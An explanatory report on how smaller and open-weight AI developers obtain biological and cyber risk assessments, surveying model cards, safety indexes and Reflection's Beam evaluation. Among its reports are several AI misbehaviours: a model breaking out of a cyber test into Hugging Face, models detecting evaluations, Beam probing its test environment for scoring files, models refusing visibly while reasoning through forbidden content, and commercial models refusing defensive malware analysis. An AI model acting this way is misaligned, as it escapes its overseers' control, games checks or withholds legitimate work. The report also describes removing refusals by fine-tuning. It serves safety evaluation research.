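# How smaller and open-weight AI developers get biological and cyber risk assessed

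## What a biological or cyber risk assessment requires, and who lacks the staff for it

An AI model that can explain virology or write software may also help someone grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. How much it would help is hard to estimate without people who know how such attacks work. A domain risk assessment is a judgment of how much a model could help cause severe harm in a field such as biology or computer security, informed by specialists in that field. Developers that make one use it to decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

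Many developers have no standing team of biosecurity or security specialists to assess their models. These count as "smaller developers" here, whatever their revenue or the size of their models. Several of the best-known developers that may fit this definition release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or licensed hosts.

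### One assessment from start to finish

The fullest public description of the procedure comes from companies that can afford it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that large AI developers fund to work on shared safety practice, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes what its members do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one case, OpenAI's testing of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025.

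A risk assessment starts by defining who the attacker is, what they already know, and where they would get stuck. A taxonomy of biological tests by the Frontier Model Forum divides making a weapon into ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. For hacking, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends using "kill chains", ordered lists of what an intruder must do, and historical worst cases such as the NotPetya malware. Specialists must find the bottleneck, the step at which most would-be attackers fail. If biologists think novices usually fail at laboratory handling, a model that can work out why an experiment failed matters more than one that recites facts about viruses.

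Developers often describe the attacker they are testing against only vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) proposes specifying six attributes before testing starts: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The assumed attacker affects how demanding the test is. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the seven figures of US dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. If they had assumed an amateur who only typed questions into the model, their test would have been much milder.

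Some of this groundwork is free. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, put a template for a whole safety framework into the public domain, with sections on qualified evaluation teams and independent assessors. A developer can copy the template in an afternoon, but assembling a qualified team takes longer.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field. The cheapest sort is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that software can usually mark. Public benchmarks include LAB-Bench for practical biology research, WMDP for knowledge close to weapons work, and Cybench for hacking. Security testers also use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. All of these need little human labour, but all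 have known faults. The answers may have been in a model's training data, and a benchmark can no longer distinguish the top models once they score near the maximum. The Forum's cyber report notes that cyber ranges may have no defenders.

Specialists write new questions and set their difficulty, and a developer can pay an outside organisation for that work. OpenAI ran four automated biology tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Two other methods are hard to automate. In red-teaming, a group of people probes a model for harmful behaviour as an adversary would. In a controlled trial, some participants get the model and others get only existing tools, such as a search engine. The trial measures uplift, the extra success that the model brings.

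A model may score low only because it declined to answer. The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused. Assessors therefore try to get the model to perform at its best, usually by testing a version with its refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until refusals fell close to zero, then trained it on biology with a web browser and, separately, on hacking challenges in a terminal. A worst-case assessment tests an open-weight model after modifying it as a capable misuser might.

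Much of that work is ordinary machine-learning engineering, which a smaller developer has the staff for, but preparing the biology data takes specialist knowledge. OpenAI made one dataset with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of the material probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They automated one part: OpenAI's o3 model inserted errors into published laboratory protocols, and gpt-oss learned to spot the errors. A newer difficulty is that models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to assume that they would act the same way outside the test. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate Apollo had observed.

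Assessors also need something to compare the model's score with. OpenAI had expert human scores for some of its biology tests. It had none for hacking, so it relied on a specialist's estimate that a professional could solve all its cyber ranges and most of the challenges.

A developer can also compare its new model with an earlier one. In what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment, the developer shows that the new model scores below one already judged safe enough to release. This takes days, relies mostly on automated benchmarks, and is usually enough for models well short of the frontier. It is the obvious choice for a company without biologists, but it depends on the reference model having been judged properly, and the benchmarks can miss a new kind of skill that changes the risk. The Forum gives the example of a new modality, such as vision, that makes a model more useful for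 laboratory work. In that case, it wants subject experts to decide whether the threat has changed.

Testing for specific bottlenecks takes a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is close to a danger threshold. Simulating long stretches of an attack, with novices carrying out the steps, costs so much that the Forum suggests doing it periodically for the whole field and applying the results to representative models. Smaller companies would benefit most if the large ones published such results in usable detail.

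A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model, or the service around it, refuses or blocks harmful requests. Software can count refusals, but it takes a specialist to recognise that an innocent-looking question is dangerous or that an alarming one is routine defensive work. Refusing defensive work also does harm. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the platform Hugging Face. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

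The last step is to decide whether the model crosses a risk threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes thresholds based on what a model can do, the likelihood or severity of harm, the computing power used in training, or a defined threat scenario. Most large developers have chosen capability. Their cyber thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but these words have no agreed meaning, so someone has to judge whether a model meets them. According to the Forum, most frontier developers keep the testers separate from the people who build the model, and some also keep them separate from whoever makes the final decision.

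Test scores alone do not settle that decision. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that, for biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached its "yellow zone" of elevated risk, and that saying more would take detailed threat modelling. Threat modelling is the first step of the procedure and the one that depends most on specialists. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons more broadly that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A developer can buy nearly all the evidence from outside, but it still has to accept the remaining risk itself, and without a specialist on staff it may struggle to judge the quality of that evidence.

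### Size and openness are separate questions

Open-weight developers are not always small, nor closed ones always large, though people often talk as if they were. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, in October 2026, and that the start-up Reflection AI released Beam, with 501 billion, a day later. Both are very large open-weight models, made by very different companies.

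Anthropic and Google DeepMind, large developers whose leading models are closed, have both published cyber thresholds. Anthropic has also compared its models' answers to bioweapons questions with those of people at different levels of expertise, which required access to such people.

OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are large companies that release open weights, in some cases alongside closed models, so "open-weight" describes a release better than a company. The evidence on their staff varies. The gpt-oss study shows that OpenAI could draw on biologists, inside or outside the company. Meta's report on Muse Spark shows that Meta runs its own assessments but doesn't identify who in the company judges the biology. Amazon has published a cyber threshold, which shows that it has a policy but is only indirect evidence of a team. Nvidia's size alone doesn't show whether it employs a virologist.

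Small developers with open weights include Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and Reflection and the non-profit Ai2 in the United States. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts Reflection's staff at around 230, up from roughly 60 the previous autumn, and its fundraising at about $4.6 billion. It estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing. FutureSearch's profile mentions no biosecurity staff, which is weak evidence that there are none. If there are none, lack of money is not the reason, since a company with that budget could hire a biosecurity team. Reflection does sell an autonomous penetration-testing tool, Laser, to approved partners, and building it almost certainly took some skill in offensive security.

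Z.ai is a similar case. It wrote a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai but doesn't give their fields of expertise. Headcount is no better a guide for Moonshot and Ai2. This report treats all four companies as smaller developers in the strict sense, but that is a working assumption that one published staff list could overturn.

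Small developers with closed models draw less attention. In 2023, for example, Inflection AI offered its chatbot Pi only through its own service. Such a company may have no more biologists than Reflection, but it can change or withdraw its model after release.

### What open weights change

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company withdrew it.

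Developers of closed models use filters to screen requests and answers, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filters out. Open-weight developers also cannot see what people do with their models, so they cannot ban abusers or learn from attempts at misuse.

This affects most steps of the assessment. The developer of a closed model may start a limited release when early results are reassuring and keep testing during it, but open weights have to be tested before release. Open weights also widen the range of attackers. Tse and colleagues describe four levels, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to groups with the resources of an AI developer, and point out that attackers at one level can help those at another, since one professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous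 at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. They see less reason for alarm about the largest open-weight models, which need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that mostly well-resourced actors could misuse them. This is less reassuring if someone else hosts the version without safeguards.

Safeguard evaluations are much less useful for open-weight models because an attacker can train the refusals away. Assessments therefore rely more on comparative risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI emphasized comparative risk more for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could not intervene after release.

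A developer can gain time for testing by releasing a model in stages, but this helps only if someone competent does the testing. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, published the weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 but planned to hold back those of a smaller version until after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

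An open-weight developer therefore has to finish a worst-case assessment before release, using biology or hacking data that takes expertise to assemble. This is the most demanding requirement of an open-weight release, and smaller developers are the least equipped to meet it. Once the weights are public, however, any outside specialist can test the model without asking permission.

### Where the judgment can come from

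A developer without specialists has four options. A government institute may test the model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have dedicated risk-assessment teams. An industry body may supply shared methods, as the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* aims to do with common threat models, evaluations and thresholds. The developer may hire or invite a third-party evaluator to test the model before the public can use or download it. Or it may release the model without specialist judgment, perhaps after running a few public benchmarks.

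Outsiders have to infer from indirect evidence which assessment route a developer took. The main source is the model cards, system cards and technical or safety reports that developers publish with their models. Surveys of these documents find uneven reporting, but a developer whose model card omits biology may have done a thorough private assessment or none. Experiments on modified models measure what an attacker with an assumed level of skill and budget could get out of the weights. When an institute or independent evaluator tests a released model, the results describe the model but don't show whether anyone qualified examined it before release. Laws and codes set out developers' obligations, but checking compliance often depends on the same documentation.

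## Surveys of what developers publish

Since mid-2025, researchers have checked developers' published documentation for particular safeguards, counted keywords in it, listed the tests developers report, and graded how fully developers describe those tests. They found that most open-weight developers publish little about biological or cyber risk.

### What the most-downloaded models document

Casper and colleagues collected download figures on 15 October 2025 from Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models. They picked the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released a general-purpose model that year, then selected each one's most-downloaded 2025 model. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and LLaDA-8B from the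 research group GSAI-ML.

They searched the technical reports and model cards for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights: keeping harmful material out of the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where copies go. They recorded whether each safeguard received no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

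Six of the ten developers mentioned safety-related data curation. Alibaba and Google each wrote at most three sentences about it, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and IBM wrote a section. Some of these passages describe later safety training, not filtering of the original training data. Filtering is more likely to survive tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing a modified model, in the gpt-oss study. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. The documentation for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 covered none of these five practices.

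The table by Casper and colleagues shows how rarely developers had reported a worst-case assessment by late 2025, but it does not count domain risk assessments in general. An ordinary biology or hacking test of the unmodified model fits none of its five categories, so a developer could have run a dozen such tests and still have a blank row. Casper and colleagues warn against reading the table as a scorecard.

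A shortage of specialists cannot be the whole reason, because seven of the ten models came from large companies. Google published biological test results for its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same year, yet its Gemma 3 documentation reports no tampering test. Some of the models may also have been too weak to justify testing. LLaDA-8B has only eight billion parameters, so its developers could reasonably have thought weapons testing pointless.

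In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) covered far more models in less depth. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their model cards for safety keywords, which they grouped by the risk categories of NIST, the US standards agency. Of the 498 cards they found, 288 contained keywords about information security and 256 contained keywords about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

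This record looks much better than the one Casper and colleagues found, probably mostly because the method counts a keyword wherever it appears. A card that forbids users to make chemical weapons would count the same as one that gives the results of a virology test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards fail. The number of cards that report a weapons-related test could therefore be far below 256. The search could also miss tests, since some developers put them in a separate technical report.

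When Chae and colleagues used software to place cards with similar wording close together, the cards grouped largely by developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while most cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, contained few.

Among the 500 models, those with many more downloads did not tend to have fuller model cards. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01) in every form of regression tried. All 500 models were popular, so this does not show whether obscure models have thinner cards.

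If model cards mostly follow each company's reporting habits, an omission is more informative when it departs from those habits. Outsiders have reason to ask why a company that normally reports biology tests left them out for one model, but they can infer little about a particular model from the omission if its developer has never reported such tests.

### Which companies report biological and cyber tests

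Ho and Berg (2025) looked directly for biological testing by eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They wrote the review, released on 13 June 2025, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They counted a model release if the developer said it had run biological risk tests and described the method and results in at least a line or two.

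Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published something about such tests. Ho and Berg found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether those companies had run any. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release open weights. xAI came closest, writing in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests, but it didn't say whether it had used them.

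The companies that did publish varied widely in how much they disclosed. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Meta wrote that it had tested its open-weight Llama 4 models for chemical, biological and related dangers, but gave no detail except that the work included red-teaming.

That review is now eighteen months old, and xAI has since published what it found missing. A newer comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then used the evidence to grade the companies, though not all of them graded every area.

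Risk assessment, one of the index's six areas, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, efforts to get the model's best performance in those tests, controlled trials with people, independent review of the company's own tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each. An F meant "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The table below gives the grades and what the institute's researchers found in each company's documentation.

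| Company and model | Biological tests reported | Cyber tests reported | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | Detailed | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Detailed | Detailed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | Detailed | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Detailed | Detailed | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmark results | Benchmark results | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, outside any risk assessment | F |
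| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No mention | No mention | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No mention | No mention | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No mention | No mention | F |

Every company that got an F is known for releasing open weights. But the grades cover only one flagship model per company, so they do not apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's later open release of Muse Spark, or the many smaller Qwen models that people download.

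Whether a survey counts a test result as risk assessment can depend on how the developer presents it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute noted the score in its Z.ai entry but did not count it as risk assessment, because Z.ai had presented it as a measure of general ability. Anthropic used the same benchmark in its cyber risk evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. The score is informative about hacking ability in either case, but Z.ai's report does not include a specialist's judgment, which is needed to determine what 43.2 percent would mean for an attacker.

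xAI's progress suggests that a company can fill a blank cheaply. Its model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, gives results on tests that include WMDP, Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. For some of them it also gives human scores. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and complained of "gaping holes" in its testing, but they still graded it slightly above the companies that had reported nothing. A smaller developer could probably do as much within days.

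The best grade was a C+. The institute found no independent review of any company's own evaluations and no controlled trial with people on any of the nine models, so smaller developers are not unusual in failing to report these.

Z.ai was the only company with an F to answer the questionnaire. It said it had not commissioned independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release, which is the only direct "no" on record among the four. The answer may not describe Z.ai's current practice, because vetted security partners tested the later GLM-5.3 before the release of its weights. It is also somewhat unclear which model the answer concerned, because the questionnaire named GLM-4.6 but the institute applied the answer to GLM-5.

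Another of Z.ai's answers suggests it may test its models internally. Z.ai said it had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations, but the question had no option for a company that had run no such evaluations. Z.ai also described a safety team of more than ten technical staff, without mentioning biologists. The team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

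An F can therefore mean that a company did no assessment or that it published none. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It adds that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels. That explanation would not apply to Mistral, a French company, which came last in the index overall.

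### What the most detailed reports leave out

Smaller developers need a realistic standard, and the most careful reports of 2025 provide one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

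- **Relevance to a threat:** which danger the test concerns, what result would raise or settle the concern, and a sample question.
- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, in what format, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- **Results:** typical scores, the uncertainty around them, and scores under other conditions.
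- **Comparison:** how human experts did on the same test, or another reference point if there are no human scores.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

The checklist leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials. It also measures only reporting quality, so a clear description of a poor test can score well.

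Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because the three were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their main model, or too little to score. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, then all three researchers settled the differences and invited the companies to object.

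Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned its conclusions. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-described test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 20 in the o3 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

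Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level with them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looked like no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1.

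Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 was the longest that Ho and Berg reviewed on biology, and it had similar problems. It included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons but gave no examples, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. In a separate trial, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. Ho and Berg point out that the trial's threshold for significant added risk was a fivefold improvement on a score of 25 percent, or 125 percent. The report did not give the maximum score, so readers could not interpret the threshold.

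Even a complete report would understate the risk if the assessors made only weak attempts to draw out the model's abilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

It would be unfair to expect a company without biologists to supply what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left out. But the company doesn't need a virologist to state which benchmark it ran, the number and format of the questions, the exact version of the model, whether refusals were active, and how human experts scored on the benchmark. Reed and colleagues note that it can copy some of these details from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

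Ho and Berg regard a poor score on public biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they consider a high score ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Benchmark results may therefore be enough for a weak model, as long as the developer tested a version that did not refuse to answer. If a model outscores the experts, its developer needs someone who can judge what that result means.

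These three reports are old and cover one field and one kind of test. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. If so, the standard for a company releasing a model now should be somewhat higher.

### What a blank can mean

Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gaps in their table: developers are not using the safeguards, they use them without documenting it, or nobody has yet developed effective ones. The third may well explain the gaps for tamper-resistant training, but not for basic biology and hacking tests, because public benchmarks for both have existed for years. A developer that reports no results from these tests either didn't run them or didn't publish the results.

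A blank is weaker evidence that a developer did no testing when more of the developers that test publish nothing about it. Let *p* be the share of developers that test and *s* the share of those that publish nothing about it. If developers that do not test always leave a blank, the chance that a developer with a blank did test is *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*). Suppose half of all developers test. If one in five of those publishes nothing about it, the chance is one in six. If four in five publish nothing, it is four in nine.

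Nobody knows the real value of *s*, and surveys of documents cannot measure it, because a developer that tests but publishes nothing about it looks the same as one that does not test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside evaluators, including government ones, prefer not to publish their full findings, and that pre-release results fall under a confidentiality agreement, but it does name those evaluators publicly. Developers that test probably withhold results more often than they hide the fact of testing, so a blank record is stronger evidence of no testing than a thin one. This is a guess based on the habits of large companies, which small ones may not share.

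**The developer ran no test.** This is the simplest explanation for a company with no specialists and a release date to meet. The best evidence would be a plain admission like Z.ai's, though that covered only outside testing. Timing can also be evidence, because a company that publishes weights a few days after it finishes training has had no time for a serious worst-case assessment of the final model. A company with neither biologists on staff nor a contract with an evaluator could still have run public benchmarks, but it probably had no specialist interpret them.

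**The developer tested and withheld the results as hazardous.** Sample questions, the names of pathogens and the prompts that worked best could help an attacker, so there is good reason to withhold them. That is a poor reason to hide that a test took place or how many questions it had. Ho and Berg make a similar point about large companies, whose reports often leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores. Secrecy also protects less when the weights are public, since anyone can run the public benchmarks on them. Secrecy is easier to defend when a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, because attackers could learn from an announcement which model to download.

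McCaslin and colleagues offer a way to check this explanation. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Under the checklist, such a statement can earn credit for the missing details. A developer that had withheld results for safety could obtain one without publishing anything dangerous. If a developer refused to try, the hazard explanation would look weaker.

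**The developer tested and withheld the results for commercial or legal reasons.** Reed and colleagues note that methods for getting the best performance from a model can be commercially valuable. Contracts with evaluators may forbid publication. A bad result could also delay a release or turn up later in a lawsuit, and Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little. Outsiders can't distinguish withheld testing from no testing. Someone with access to the records, such as an auditor, a regulator or an employee willing to talk, would have to tell the two apart. An evaluator could also help by publishing a list of the models it has tested, even without the results.

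Other explanations are more innocent. The developer may have tested an earlier, stronger model and seen no need to repeat the work. The information may also exist somewhere the survey did not look. For example, Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it.

The simplest way to reduce this uncertainty is to ask developers directly. A useful questionnaire would ask about biological and cyber risk separately, let companies say they had run no tests, and ask who interpreted the results. A failure to reply would be weak evidence that a company had run no tests. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, but neither did xAI, which had already published its test results.

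## What smaller developers disclosed with their 2026 models

Reflection published much more about its first model than the Future of Life Institute had found for the four companies it graded F. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from biological and cyber tests of Beam, names most of the outside firms involved, and connects the results to the decision to release the weights. This is one example of how a smaller developer can get its model assessed, but it doesn't show how many others do the same, and few small companies have as much money as Reflection.

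### How Reflection reached its rating

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that final red-teaming and evaluations were still under way that day and only a select group could try an early version. Reflection had already said it would release the weights later that month, and it did so on 16 October, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*.

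The technical report is dated November, so it came out at least two weeks after the weights. Reflection may have published the safety results earlier, because its advertisement for a safety researcher, *Member of Technical Staff*, refers to a separate Beam Safety Technical Report. The technical report describes the outside evaluations as "predeployment" and says the trial with human participants used a pre-launch version, but it doesn't date the benchmark runs.

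Reflection rates its models under its own Open Safety Framework. A model is "Limited" if it neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threat compared with similar open-weight models. For hacking, a model is "Critical" if it contributes decisively to a severe attack or a broad weakening of defences that no released open model, and no frontier model without robust safeguards, would have made possible.

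Reflection AI rated Beam as Limited for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and presents that rating as meeting its threshold for release. But it doesn't say who made the decision or what test result would have changed it. Reflection also considered "broader societal factors" in its ratings, including the practical obstacles to building a weapon and the benefit of open models to defenders. It doesn't say how much weight it gave these factors, so a reader can't tell whether they or the tests determined the ratings.

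Reflection AI's job advertisement is for a researcher to run evaluations for biological, cyber and other severe risks, to inform ratings and launch decisions. The company asks for a graduate degree in computer science or machine learning, or equivalent experience in AI safety, and doesn't ask for any biology. That fits a company that gets its biological expertise from outside, though one advertisement is little evidence of who else works there. The duties include pre-release testing with government institutes, but the evaluators named in the Beam report are all private organisations.

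### Beam's biology scores

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, wrote the automated biology tests. Reflection ran them three times each on Beam and 12 other open models.

| Test | What the model must do | Human expert reference | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer questions on routine laboratory work | 33% | 48.5% | 8th | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
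| World-Class Biology | Write answers to advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 8th | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 21.1% | 52% | Joint 3rd | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer questions on laboratory work with pathogens of weapons concern | 31% | 61% | 1st | Beam, 61% |
| Fragment design | Divide a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could rejoin | None given | 82.1% | 11th | GLM-5.2 and two others, 100% |
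| Screening evasion | Disguise a DNA sequence from the checks on commercial orders | None given | 27.9% | 11th | Kimi K3, 46.2% |

Beam outscored the experts on all four knowledge tests and ranked highest on the one closest to weapons work. High scores on such tests are ambiguous, as Ho and Berg argued, but Beam's scores support Reflection's narrower claim that Beam resembles models people can already download. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other.

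The two DNA tasks, which require the model to use software tools over several steps, used only ten sequences each. Beam's average on screening evasion was low, but when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence, its score rose to 51.6 percent and its rank to fifth. The higher figure may matter more for misuse, since an attacker can try several times. On both tasks, Beam also searched its test environment for files about how it was scored, but found nothing useful.

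Reflection describes its methods in enough detail to show another weakness, which is that three of the models it tested also marked answers. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b served as a jury for the written answers in World-Class Biology, the disguised sequences, and a separate test of refusals. Experts wrote the marking guide for World-Class Biology, but the jury decided whether each answer satisfied it. The other three knowledge tests don't have this problem, because software checks whether the model chose exactly the right set of options.

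Reflection reports most of the benchmark details that a company can supply without biologists, including the version of each test, the marking method and the expert scores.

### Refusals, and who checked them

The refusal test contains 398 high-risk biology requests, and Beam refused 64.6 percent of them. Only Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1 percent. gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3 percent, and none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 percent. Beam also responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of the harmless biology questions. Its safety training clearly had an effect, but Beam still did not refuse more than a third of the high-risk requests.

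Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, to attack Beam with an automated red-teaming system. The system could make up to 200 attempts per scenario to get operational help with a biological weapon. Reflection reports that attempts rarely worked and that fewer than half of the biological scenarios were breakable. The company says there were 50 biological scenarios, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 150.

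The companies Handshake and Mercor also supplied a combined 1,500 hours of human red-teaming for Beam, across 13 categories of harm ranging from biological weapons to copyright. An even split would be about 115 hours per category. Reflection doesn't disclose the actual split or the testers' qualifications, so the biological testing could have been a serious exercise or a few days of attempts by generalists.

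The red-teamers did some of their testing on a different model from the one people can download. Reflection trained one version of Beam mainly for ability and another for safe behaviour, then combined them. The red-teamers attacked variants of the safety version as well as the final model. In Reflection's own tests, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4 percent, in relative terms, when it combined the two, so results from the safety version would make the released model look slightly safer than it is.

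Refusal rates can also mislead if the grader reads only the final answer. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the security firm Superagent, found cases where a model refused in its visible answer but worked through the forbidden material in its reasoning. On standard benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 scored 93.8 out of 100 for safety, close to Claude Opus 4.8 at 95. When an AI attacker adapted its approach and the graders read the reasoning too, Kimi fell to 58 and Claude to 90. The second set of scores came from only about 12 attack ideas per category, so they are better evidence of the direction of the drop than of its size. Reflection doesn't say whether its jury read Beam's reasoning, which is visible to anyone who runs the model.

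### The trial with twenty novices

The most unusual part of Reflection's assessment was a small trial with human participants. An outside provider recruited people who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. With no help except the model, they had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory.

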